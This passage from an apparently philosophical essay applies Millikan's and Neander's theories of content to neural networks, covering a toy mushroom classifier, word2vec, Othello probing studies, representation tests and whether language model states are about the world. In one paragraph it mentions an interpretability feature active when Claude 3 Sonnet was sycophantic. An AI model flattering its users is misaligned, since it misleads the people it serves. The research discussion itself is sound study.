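If h2's activation represents anything, it most resembles this kind of representation. An activation of 1 leads directly to the subtraction, and the network has no separate goals for this step to depend on. The directive content comes from the activation's derived function, which is to produce the effect that follows when all goes well, in this case a lower output. "Lower the alarm by two" is therefore a plausible directive content, paired with whichever description is correct.

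The balance between describing and directing could change if other parts of the network also used h2. Suppose the park wants photographs of every mushroom with both marks for a guidebook, and trains a second output that picks them out using a weight of 1 from h2. The same activation now lowers one output and raises another, so its content is no longer a single instruction. A mushroom doesn't have to be harmless to belong in the guidebook, but both outputs work properly only if h2 is active when the mushroom has both marks. This makes "red and spotted" a better candidate for the content than before. In large networks, where many later units may use the same activation for different purposes, we might expect contents to become more purely descriptive in the same way.

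### Word embeddings

The most developed application of these ideas to a real network concerns word2vec, a method for turning words into lists of numbers, or embeddings. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced it in 2013. A talk notice from Umeå University describes it as one of the first widely applied embedding methods and as relatively simple, which makes it a good place to start.

In its best-known version, the program learns to predict which words appear near a given word. *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment* (2019) gives the example of a sentence in which "the", "red", "is" and "chasing" appear near "cat". The program learns to assign these words a higher probability than words picked at random, such as "democracy" or "smear".

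The program keeps two lists of numbers for every word, an embedding for when it is the given word and a neighbor list for when it is a possible neighbor. The program multiplies the embedding of "cat" by the neighbor list for "chasing", number by number, and adds up the results to get a score s. It then turns the score into a probability that the pair is genuine, using the formula 1/(1 + e^−s).

Suppose the embedding of "cat" is (1, 0) and the neighbor list for "chasing" is (0.5, 1). The score is 0.5 and the probability is about 0.62. Since the pair is genuine, the probability should be 1, so the error is 0.38. With a step size of 1, the program adds 0.38 times each list to the other. The embedding becomes about (1.19, 0.38), the neighbor list becomes about (0.88, 1), and the probability rises to 0.81. If "chasing" had been a random word, the program would have moved the lists in the opposite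 direction. After many such steps, words that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings.

In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory argues that these embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations and that they describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. His approach focuses mainly on the consumer of the representations. Millikan's conditions suggest a way to fill in the details, although Mallory may divide the algorithm differently.

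The neighbor lists are the natural consumer, because they use the embedding of "cat" to predict which words appear near "cat". They succeed when the words they give high probability do appear near it in the texts. Whether cats really chase things affects this success only through what people write, so the condition that explains the success is a fact about the contexts of the word "cat". Like the hen's call, the embedding also has a directive side, which would be something like "make 'chasing' likely and 'democracy' unlikely".

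The producer is harder to identify. When the network receives the word "cat", its first layer retrieves the same embedding every time. The training program fitted that embedding to the texts, so it has a better claim to be the producer. By contrast, h2 produces a new activation for every mushroom. According to the notice from Umeå University, the talk would take up debates including what exactly carries the content in a neural network and what role designers' intentions play.

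Mallory also argues that embeddings meet Millikan's condition about rules, because changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what they represent. The scores give a simple case. Suppose the program draws one random word for each genuine neighbor, and "chasing" turns up near "cat" four times as often as it is drawn as a random word for "cat". The best probability for the pair is 4/5, and the score that gives it is about 1.39. If the ratio were eight to one, the best score would be about 2.08. As long as the lists are long enough to fit all the pairs, each doubling of that ratio adds about 0.69 to the score. Even an embedding that no word has ever had would then stand for a definite set of contexts.

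Mallory's distinction between the content of an embedding and the contents of its features is consistent with this account. Suppose one direction in the embedding space is associated with words that often appear near "fur". The embedding of "cat" describes the contexts of "cat", but the direction occurs in the embeddings of many words, so it can't describe the contexts of any one of them. Shea contrasts the number of waggles in a bee's dance, which is a complete claim about the distance to the nectar even if we ignore the dance's direction, with the words "is tall", which aren't a claim until we add a name. The direction for "fur" is more like "is tall", because it contributes to a description only once we know which word it belongs to.

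In the mushroom network, meaning also depends on whether we consider the activations together or separately. When h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, the two activations together correspond to a mushroom with exactly one mark, but h2's 0 alone corresponds only to a mushroom that doesn't have both marks. This example leaves open whether the states of larger language models represent more than words.

### Frogs, flies and Neander's alternative

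A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small and dark moves past, and the frog shoots out its tongue. The moving thing is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet. If the signal means that there is a fly, or food, then it is false when the frog snaps at a pellet. If it means that there is something small, dark and moving, then it is true, even though the pellet isn't food. This signal has helped frogs in places where small dark moving things were mostly flies and flies were food, so their history seems to support all three interpretations.

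Bergman (2021) defines a theory as having the indeterminacy problem when it fails to give some representations a unique content. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga uses the example of dragonflies that hunt mosquitoes to distinguish two forms of the problem. In the horizontal form, the candidate contents are successive links in a causal chain, such as the mosquito and the pattern of light it casts on the dragonfly's eye. In the vertical form, they are different properties of the same thing, such as being a mosquito, being small, being nutritious and not being poisonous.

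Millikan says the frog's signal means frog food, because the tongue mechanism's function is to feed the frog, which patterns of light can't do. Artiga agrees that this solves the horizontal problem but says it doesn't solve the vertical one. The prey had to be nutritious, small enough to catch and free of poison, and each of these properties helped explain why catching it was a success.

Critics have argued that this commits Millikan to absurdly detailed contents. A frog gains nothing from an infected fly, or from a healthy one with a crow nearby, so the signal ought to mean "food that is not infected, with no crow about". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Millikan replies that the producer would have to be sensitive to such things for the signal to mean this. Nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries the information that a fly is healthy and no crow is nearby, so the visual system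 can't have the function of producing signals that correspond to these conditions.

The same considerations partly settle what h2's value of 1 means. It could mean "harmless", because every mushroom in this forest with both marks is harmless, so the inputs carry information about harmlessness. They carry no information about pesticide, so the value doesn't mean "harmless and free of pesticide". It also doesn't just mean that x1 and x2 are both 1, because the flag has to be right about the mushroom, not about the camera's numbers.

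So we still have to choose between "red and spotted" and "harmless after all". We can't dismiss having both marks as merely the cause of h2's activation. Even if we hold h2 at 1, subtracting two gives the right answer only because h1 is at 2, and h1 is at 2 because the mushroom has both marks. Artiga thinks the vertical problem survives in just this kind of case. If Millikan is right about frogs, though, "harmless after all" seems the closer parallel, since having spots isn't what makes an output of 0 correct, just as being dark isn't what makes a fly nourishing.

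The philosopher Karen Neander defends an alternative based on the system that produces the signal. On her theory, a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to by producing that state. The frog's visual system responds to things because they are small, dark and moving, not because they are nutritious, so its signals represent small, dark, moving things. Light is also part of the causal chain, but Neander argues that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the thing in front of the frog, and not the other way round, so the signal is about the thing.

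Neander developed this theory for perception in animals. If we extend it to h2, h2's activation means "red and spotted". h2's incoming weights and bias make it respond to the two marks, which it does by responding to the camera's numbers. Harmlessness has no effect on the camera, so h2 doesn't respond to it. A red spotted mushroom from a poisonous species would activate h2 just as strongly, and on Neander's theory the activation would be true.

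The two theories also differ on the second forest, where a mushroom is poisonous only if it has both marks. h2 is active for the same mushrooms there as in the first forest, so Neander's theory gives its activation the same content in both. On the version of Millikan's theory that favors "harmless after all", the activation has that meaning in the first forest and directs the output unit to lower the alarm. In the second forest, it means "poisonous" and directs the output unit to raise the alarm.

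A story by Paul Pietroski, which the Stanford Encyclopedia retells, is meant to support the first kind of answer. A mutation makes creatures called kimu respond to red. They enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers, which happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state represents a place without predators, although it seems obvious that the kimu are just looking at something red.

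The story is less persuasive when applied to h2. We think the kimu see red partly because we imagine them enjoying it, and h2 doesn't enjoy anything. Neander's answer does fit how researchers usually label units, by the inputs that activate them. But such a label leaves out why training gave h2 a negative outgoing weight in one forest and a positive one in the other, and we might expect a functional theory to help explain that.

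We could also accept every candidate and say that h2 represents the mushroom as red, spotted and harmless at once. Artiga objects to this in the case of the dragonfly, because a theory should also give contents that fit our intuitions and scientists' explanations. Neander made the point with a theory on which every mental state means that today is Tuesday, which would be a terrible theory even though it gives every state exactly one content.

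Bergman (2024) considers some indeterminacy acceptable in these theories, which seems reasonable for h2. Its training never included a red, spotted, poisonous mushroom, so it is not surprising that its history doesn't settle whether the activation would be false for one. It would be more worrying if the history didn't settle whether mud makes the activation false, but Millikan and Neander agree that mud does so when the mushroom is poisonous.

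### Are layers really producers and consumers?

This analysis treats h2 and the output unit as two cooperating mechanisms, like a hen and her chicks. Someone might object that they are just successive steps in a single calculation. The boundary between them is also unclear, since the weight of −2 is both h2's outgoing weight and one of the output unit's incoming weights.

The unclear boundary between h2 and the output unit affects which number carries the content, but not what the content is. If the weight belongs to the output unit, h2 produces a 1 and the output unit subtracts two. If the weight belongs to h2, h2 produces a −2 and the output unit adds it. Either way, the number corresponds to the same mushrooms and has the same effect on the flag.

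A middle layer in a deeper network can also be both the consumer of one layer and the producer for the next, since Millikan allows this in animals. There is some evidence that a bee watching a dance first marks the nectar's position on a map in its brain, then uses the map to fly there. Millikan counts both the dance and the mark as pushmi-pullyu representations, so the mechanism that makes the mark is both a consumer of the dance and the producer of the mark.

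A more important requirement is that the producer and consumer be suited to each other. Millikan writes that cooperating mechanisms must have been "selected or tuned" to work together. Gradient descent does tune h2 and the output unit to each other, because each change to h2's incoming weights depends on its outgoing weight, and each change to the outgoing weight depends on how active h2 is. In a network that got all its weights right by chance, h2 and the output unit would fit together just as well, but no training step would have tuned them to each other. This is a reason to deny that h2's activation means anything in that network, even though it has the same effects.

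However, if so little is enough for representation, many things in the body will be representations too. When food reaches the stomach, cells in its lining release the hormone gastrin, which prompts other cells to produce acid. Natural selection has suited these cells to one another, and the hormone's level varies with the food. By Millikan's conditions, the hormone seems to describe food as present and to direct the other cells to make acid. The stomach would then contain something that was about food, even though the stomach itself would still be about nothing. Millikan's defenders could accept this, since people call hormones chemical signals. Anyone who finds it absurd will have the same doubt about h2.

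In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) classes the activations of hidden units as statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data. Wu allows that some theories may reasonably call these representations, but is interested in a more demanding kind. A state of this kind must stand for something, and later processing must be sensitive to what it stands for, not merely to its place in a statistical space. It must also be possible for the state to be wrong in a way that the system's own organization registers.

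h2 doesn't clearly meet the requirement about later processing. The output unit multiplies whatever it receives by −2, and it would do the same if the 1 came from a loose wire. A chick might respond in the same way to a recording of its mother's call, though, and Millikan notes that bees apparently don't understand their own dances. After dancing, a bee flies back to the nectar by the roundabout route on which it first found it, while the bees that watched take the direct route. On her theory, what makes the dance a representation is the history of the bees' responses, which doesn't depend on their understanding it.

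Wu's requirement about error is harder to meet. During training, wrong outputs lead to corrections, so in a sense the whole arrangement registers mistakes. Nothing registers them once the network is running on a ranger's phone. If mud activates h2, the network gives a false answer and is not corrected, even if the ranger eats the mushroom and discovers the mistake.

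## How could one find out which function a unit has?

In the mushroom network, we could read h2's role off the formulas and follow its training by hand. Nobody can do this with a network that has millions of weights, so researchers do experiments instead. An experiment can show what a unit responds to, what the network now uses it for, or what training shaped it to do. These usually go together, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another, but luck and damage can separate them even in h2:

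| Version of h2 | Is it active when both marks are present? | Does the network use it to cancel the double count? | Did training fit it to do so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained normally | yes | yes | yes |
| outgoing weight later set to 0 | yes | no | yes |
| bias later changed to −3 | no | no | yes |
| correct from the start by chance | yes | yes | no |

Only the last column bears directly on h2's proper function. The other two can still be evidence of it, just as a sharp edge is evidence that a flint was once a tool, because weights seldom become usefully arranged by chance.

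### Reading a property from the activations

To find out what a group of units responds to, researchers usually train a second, much smaller program called a probe. They run the trained network on many inputs, record the activations, and label each record with the property of interest, such as whether the mushroom has both marks. They then train the probe to predict the labels from the activations, keeping the network's weights fixed, and test it on new inputs. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, whereas a nonlinear probe has hidden units of its own.

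A probe on h2 would get a perfect score for both "red and spotted" and "harmless despite its marks", because the two always go together in the forest. So we can't use probing to choose between them. Probing also can't reveal when an activation is false. In *Use and usability*, a review of how different fields understand representation, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) imagine someone wearing glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. This person reaches left for things on the right. Yet the states of their visual system depend on the scene as closely as anyone else's, and so carry just as much information.

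A probe's high score may also be due to the inputs rather than to anything the network computes. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well one could predict the property from some simple part of the input, and the ceiling is how well one could predict it from the whole input. One then judges the probe by how far its score rises from the floor toward the ceiling.

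Garg tested this on small networks that estimate an effect by combining the results of several studies. Each study reports its own margin of error, but the network has to infer how much the true effects differ between studies. Garg probed for the total weight the studies deserve, which depends on both. The probe scored 0.64, where 1 would be perfect, on the kind of data the network was trained on, and 0.40 on data where the reported errors mattered more. The score fell because the new data contained less to find, not because the network had become worse at the task. The floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09 and the ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, so the probe covered (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01), or 78 per cent, of the distance between them before the change, and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09), or 82 per cent, after it.

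### A network that learned Othello

The best-known probing experiment concerns the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network of the same type as the GPT language models to predict legal moves in Othello. The network received only lists of moves, in which each square was an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. This accuracy did not come just from memorising games,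 since a network trained without any games that began with one of the four opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. These are the lowest error rates for any layer:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

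They concluded that the network encoded the board, but not in a simple linear form. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that using a nonlinear probe leaves this uncertain, because the probe itself may have computed the board. The same kind of probe did badly on the untrained network, which partly answers this objection.

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a better answer in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained the probe to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With this change, a linear probe got up to 99.6 per cent of squares right.

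The mushroom example helps explain why this worked. A disc is black if it is the mover's and the mover is Black, or if neither is true. This is the same pattern as "harmless if it has both marks or neither", which no network without hidden units can compute. So a linear probe can't turn "mine" into "black", even if the activations also indicate whose turn it is, but a nonlinear probe can. The nonlinear probes may therefore have computed part of the answer themselves, though only the last step, from "mine" to "black".

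Later studies have mostly confirmed that such networks encode the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that all of them learned the layout of the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier work had found linear encodings of the board even in networks with a single layer. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports linear probes that are about 99.4 per cent accurate in the upper layers.

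A network may still track the game unreliably even if the board can be read from its activations. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested networks trained on game records against opponents designed to expose their errors, starting from 1,000 openings. For most of the networks, at least one opponent exposed an error almost every time.

### Changing the activations

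A network may not use everything a probe can find. To test what it does use, researchers change activations while the network runs and see how the output changes. The simplest change is to set a unit to zero, as we did with h2, which raised the output for red spotted mushrooms to 2.

Li and colleagues made a more specific change by adjusting the activations until the probe indicated a different disc on one chosen square. They then let the network finish its prediction, compared the altered board's legal moves with the same number of the network's top predictions, and counted every wrong or missing move as an error. Over 1,000 positions the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Such boards never appeared in training, so the network probably wasn't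 just relying on memorized positions.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a multiple of the linear probe's weights for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, which left 0.10 errors on average. They also found that the network has another way to find legal moves besides using the encoded board. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does, and this becomes more common towards the end. They suggest a simpler rule may be enough when few squares are empty. Changing the encoded board still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, so the network seems to use both methods.

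An edit can also change something narrower than the experimenter thinks. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses causal tracing, in which researchers gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it normally completes with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for the tower's name so that it no longer gave this answer, then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brought "Paris" back. After they retrained a layer found this way, the model placed the tower in Rome and even recommended flying there to see it. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers concludes that causal tracing doesn't reveal a robust representation of the fact.

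Even a perfect experiment of this kind would only reveal a present causal role.

### Tests for representation

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines probes and interventions into tests for whether a pattern of activations represents a property. There are three criteria:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. A probe that succeeds on new inputs shows this.
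- **Use.** The network uses this information to perform its task. Removing the information, while leaving the rest unchanged, should make the output worse in the way one would expect.
- **Misrepresentation.** It must be possible for the activations to be wrong about the property. They are wrong about a particular input if correcting them improves the output in the way one would expect.

When we remove information to test whether a model uses it, the output has to change in the way one would expect. Suppose a language model is continuing "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular, the two should become about equally likely. If the model switched to "was", it might do worse, but that wouldn't show that it had been using information about number.

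It is also hard to edit one property without changing others, because the same activations may carry information about many properties. An edit meant to remove the grammatical number of "man" might also garble information about the sentence's structure. Harding therefore suggests training several probes for the target property and others for the properties that should stay the same. A good edit makes all the probes for the target property less certain and hardly affects the others. Nobody can train a probe for every property, so the result is always a matter of degree.

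When mud on a plain red mushroom looks like spots to the mushroom network, h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and the output is 0, though it should be 1. Correcting only h2, to 0, changes the output to 2, which is also off by 1. To get the right output, we have to set h1 to 1 as well. By the test for misrepresentation, the two activations together misrepresent the mushroom, even if a theory of content also lets us call h2's activation false on its own.

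Chalmers finds similar ideas behind many theories of mental content. An information principle makes content depend on what a state correlates with under the relevant conditions, and a use principle makes it depend on the processing and behaviour the state leads to. He thinks information works better for perception and use for abstract concepts such as addition, though use often leaves the content indeterminate. He doesn't count misrepresentation as a third principle, because it seems to be a condition any adequate theory should meet rather than something that determines content. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria, and also objects that Harding's tests are relative to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general.

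The choice of task matters for proper functions too. Harding stipulates what the network's task is, and intends followers of Millikan, among others, to adapt the tests to their own theories. The network that got its weights by chance would pass all the tests as they stand, because it carries the same information as the trained network, uses it in the same way, and makes the same mistake about mud. To make the tests fit Millikan's theory, we would have to add the requirement that the activations are *for* flagging mushrooms, which we can learn only from their history.

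### Looking at training itself

Researchers can save copies of a network throughout its training and repeat the experiments above on each copy, whereas biologists usually have to reconstruct how a trait evolved from fossils and living relatives. The copies let researchers see when a unit began to respond to a property, when the network began to rely on the unit, and whether the loss fell at the same time. But many things change together during training, so these observations don't establish which errors led to which changes.

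Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, address this more directly. They start from a puzzle about networks that predict one item at a time, such as the next move or word. These networks often compute features that are no help with the very next item. Training could produce such a feature in three ways:

- **direct learning**, because it helps to predict the next item after all;
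- **pre-caching**, because it helps with a later prediction, when the network looks back at this point in the sequence;
- **circuit sharing**, because the network uses the same weights at every point in the sequence, so what it learns at one point also affects the others.

They first train a network and use linear probes to find the direction in its activations that corresponds to each feature. They then retrain it from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, so that it goes through the same changes. At each step, they split the gradient into three parts, one for each of the ways above, and calculate how far each part moves each feature towards its final form. They add up these amounts to get each part's overall influence.

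We can similarly split the gradient for h2's outgoing weight according to which mushroom it came from. All of the push from −1 towards −2 comes from the red spotted one.

Rofin and colleagues applied their method to an Othello network. At any point in a game, the state of some squares does not affect which moves are legal next, and linear probes are less accurate on these squares than on the rest. The table shows a 95 per cent confidence interval for each influence. Positive numbers mean that the influence moves the feature towards its final form.

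| Source of the push | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Direct learning clearly contributed only to the encoding of squares that matter for the next move. The encoding of the other squares came mostly from circuit sharing and partly from pre-caching. Rofin and colleagues think this helps explain why other researchers have found the encoded board fragile, especially where different boards allow the same next moves.

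Rofin and colleagues also tested pre-caching by preventing it. In one artificial task, the first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of whatever most often followed the letter A in the first. Registering that the previous item was an A doesn't help the network predict the random items, but it needs this information for the second half. The network couldn't learn the task at all when they stopped errors in later predictions from affecting how it processed earlier items.

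Rofin and colleagues call the usual approach to features "teleological" because it considers what features do in the finished network. On Millikan's theory, the word would suit their own method better. If we accept that the update rule has the function of reducing errors, and that weights can inherit functions from it, their method gives evidence of what those functions are. If weights encode a square because this reduced errors about the next move, their function is to help predict the next move. In the artificial task, the function of registering an A is to help with later predictions.

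Circuit sharing is harder to interpret. The encoding of an irrelevant square may be a by-product, like men's nipples, which exist because women need them and both sexes develop in largely the same way. We would not normally say that a man's nipples are for feeding babies. But a chameleon's brown skin is for hiding it even when no predators are nearby, and the Othello case seems closer to this. A square that makes no difference now may matter two moves later, and the same weights have to process it in both cases. The comparison with nipples would fit better if the feature could never be useful at that point in a sequence.

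Even if we accept all this, the method has limits. The direct part of the gradient includes every way the activations at a given point affect the next prediction, not just the effects of the feature under study. Training might therefore strengthen one feature because another in the same activations reduced errors, much as a flying fish's weight came along with a body that was useful for other reasons. One could test for this by removing the feature from saved copies of the network and checking whether errors increased at the stages when training was strengthening it. The method also depends on a probe to identify the feature, and the calculation is approximate because it treats each training step as very small.

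### When the unit is the wrong thing to ask about

Rofin and colleagues trace directions in the activations instead of single units, and there is a good reason for this. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations can be negative. The network encodes a curve in an image as (1, 1) and a patch of fur as (1, −1), and adds the two when both are present:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
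| curve only | 1 | 1 |
| fur only | 1 | −1 |
| curve and fur | 2 | 0 |

Unit 1 is active for curves and for fur, while unit 2 is inactive when both are present. Neither unit alone is enough to tell what is in the image, but half the sum of their activations gives the curve, and half the difference gives the fur. Removing unit 1 damages both features. There may be no single answer here to what unit 1 is for. It would make more sense to ask about the direction (1, 1) and the weights that produce it and respond to it.

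This kind of sharing lets a network have more features than units, as long as few features are active at once. Chalmers describes a 2024 study of a layer with more than 10,000 units in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to reproduce the layer's activations after passing them through a much wider layer in which almost every unit is zero. The largest autoencoder had 34 million units in its wide layer, with only around 100 active at a time. Each of these units corresponds to a direction in the original activations. One was active mainly for text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked obsessively about the bridge.

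Just under half of these features seemed interpretable, although Claude itself interpreted them. Other bridges could also activate the Golden Gate feature. Another feature was active when the model was being sycophantic, but as Chalmers points out, someone can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy. So we can't infer what a feature represents, let alone its function, from a label that fits when the feature is active.

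The autoencoder also learns its features from the finished network, so they don't show how training shaped it. Finding out whether training fitted the network's weights to produce a certain direction would require something like the method of Rofin and colleagues. Directions also may not always be the right things to assign functions to. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a network may contain several kinds of thing that carry content, in several formats. A single unit could be one of them, as h2 arguably is, while its neighbours in the same layer have functions only as parts of a larger pattern.

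## Are a language model's inner states about words or about the world?

A large language model is a network that continues text. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each one into a list of numbers. The network's layers transform these lists, and the last layer gives every possible next token a probability. In pre-training, the longest stage of training, the program compares these probabilities with the token that came next in human-written text and changes the network's weights to make that token more probable.

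When a model reads "Paris is in", some pattern of activation inside it makes "France" the likely next token. The pattern might represent that Paris is in France, or only that "France" tends to come next. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* raises the general question of whether such patterns represent things like grapefruits and governments or merely words and syntax. Mallory takes the second view of word embeddings, but a language model contains much more than embeddings.

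In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) trace the doubt that a language model's inner states are about the world to two thought experiments. Stevan Harnad asked whether someone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where looking up one unknown string just leads to others. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two castaways on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Its replies may look sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut, so it is hard to see how its signals could be about coconuts.

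### What next-token prediction rewards

Suppose that "Paris is in" is always followed by either "France" or "Belgium", because some of the training texts come from novels in which Belgium has conquered France. Let f be a pattern of activation with the value 1 after "Paris is in", and let w be the weight by which f raises the score of "France" relative to "Belgium". The probability of "France" is then 1/(1 + e^−w).

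If w starts at 0, the probability is 0.5. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so it starts at 0.69. When the text continues with "France", the slope of the loss is −0.5, so a step of size 1 raises w to 0.5. The probability rises to 0.62 and the loss falls to 0.47. A text that continues with "Belgium" lowers w. If nine texts in ten continue with "France", the increases and decreases in w balance when the probability is 0.9 and w is about 2.2.

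This calculation depends only on the texts. If Paris were in Belgium and people had somehow written the same texts, w would still end up at 2.2. It would end up at 0 if Paris stayed where it is but half the texts put it in Belgium.

Millikan doesn't discuss language models, but her conditions for representation seem to make f's content a fact about words. The consumer of f is whatever turns it into a prediction, and this consumer succeeded in training whenever "France" came next. The position of Paris helps to explain why people wrote "France", but it belongs to a more detailed explanation, as does the source of the heart's electrical impulses. The mushroom network's flag had to be right about the mushroom and not just about the camera's numbers, whereas the language model's prediction only has to be right about the text, because that is all the loss measures.

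A third candidate lies between the words and the city, which is that people believe that Paris is in France. Two unusual cases are enough to separate all three:

| Case in which f is active | "'France' is likely to come next" | "People believe that Paris is in France" | "Paris is in France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a geography textbook | true | true | true |
| one of the novels about the conquest | false | true | true |
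| a geography textbook, on the night after a secret treaty gives Paris to Belgium | true | true | false |

Goldstein and Levinstein reply to sceptics who deny that language models represent the world. One of the sceptics' reasons is that nobody trained the models to do so. The training goal alone doesn't settle whether they do. Natural selection favours only what leads to more descendants, yet a frog's signal is about flies (or small dark things), not descendants. To work out what the signal is about, we ask which conditions in the world the frog's success depended on, and we can ask the same about a model's success at predicting tokens.

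### Two conditions for reaching the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model's states can be about the world. The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, published in 2026, takes two conditions for this from teleosemantics. The states must have suitable causal and informational relations to things in the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying this information. Linking the word "dog" to a picture of a dog would not be enough, since that only connects one representation to another and doesn't explain why the picture is about dogs.

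For the first condition, they appeal to a chain that runs from Paris to the people who know it, then to their texts, and then to the model. Most of us are connected to enriched uranium only through what we have read or heard, and our thoughts are still about uranium. They add that the structure of language often mirrors the structure of events. "Veni, vidi, vici", for example, lists Caesar's arrival, look round and victory in the order they happened.

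Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a difficulty with such chains because words often occur without the things they name. We talk about coconuts when there are none nearby, and about things that are past, merely possible or fictional. The difficulty is less serious for the sentence about Paris, which concerns the city's permanent location rather than what is in front of the speaker. But Paris was in France throughout the period that most of the texts come from, so f can't vary with that fact. To find any information here, we have to compare cities and see whether the model's states for Paris, Rome and Madrid differ in a way that corresponds to their countries.

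*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) accepts that people connect models to the world through training texts and feedback, but argues that nothing guarantees that a model represents the world, because people can easily distort the truth on its way to the model. On Millikan's theory, representation doesn't require such a guarantee, since a beaver's splash means danger even if most splashes are false alarms.

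Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, questions the whole approach. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the link between a representation and what it represents from four other things that people call grounding, such as links between words. Cojocariu argues that those four are only concepts about grounding, and that stating further conditions just adds a fifth. But a theory of how states come to be about Paris only has to state the right conditions, without itself making any state be about Paris. If the theory is true, whether a model's states are about Paris depends on whether they meet those conditions.

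Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the second condition much harder to meet than the first, since many things carry information about Paris without having the function of doing so. They distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from any ultimate functions it performs by predicting tokens. In Millikan's terms, these ultimate functions would come later in a series, as the heart's function of supplying the organs with oxygen comes after its function of pumping blood. A model trained to give accurate answers might have the ultimate function of telling people where Paris is. They look for such functions in both pre-training and fine-tuning, and are more confident about fine-tuning.

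### What pre-training can select for

There are far more ways of writing about the world than there are states of the world. Suppose there are 200 cities, and 50 kinds of sentence whose continuation depends on a city's country. A model that learned every combination separately during pre-training would need 10,000 associations. A model that learned each city's country, and how each kind of sentence depends on the country, would need only 250.

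The better a model predicts text, the fewer bits it needs to store that text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so "France" takes 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits at 0.9. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the most efficient way to compress texts about a structured part of the world is to represent what produced them. If so, training a model to predict such texts pushes it to form those representations.

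Suppose the model uses a pattern g wherever it matters which country Paris is in. It makes "France" likely after "Paris is in", "French" likely after "She moved to Paris to improve her", and "euros" likely after "In Paris he paid in". Under Millikan's rule of generality, we should look for what these successes have in common. They don't share a next token, and the most obvious thing they do share is a city in France. So g is more plausibly about Paris than f is.

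But the people who wrote the training texts also believe that Paris is in France. European maps of the seventeenth century often showed California as an island. If we trained a model on texts by people who trusted those maps, a single pattern for "California is an island" could help it predict sentences about ferries, coasts and voyages, and would save just as many bits as a pattern for a true belief. Those who think a model's inner states are about the world could call the California pattern false, and point out that most patterns of its kind succeeded because the writers were right. But it isn't clear that the writers' being right explains anything further about the predictions, since texts by writers who agree with one another are equally predictable whether or not the writers are mistaken.

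This may be why Coelho Mollo and Millière make a weaker claim about pre-training than about fine-tuning, and limit it to certain domains. Their main example is the network that learned to encode an Othello board from lists of moves. A computer produced the training games by choosing legal moves at random, so no player's beliefs about the board influenced the text. The rules of Othello also define the discs, squares and legal moves exactly, whereas ordinary writing has few strict rules.

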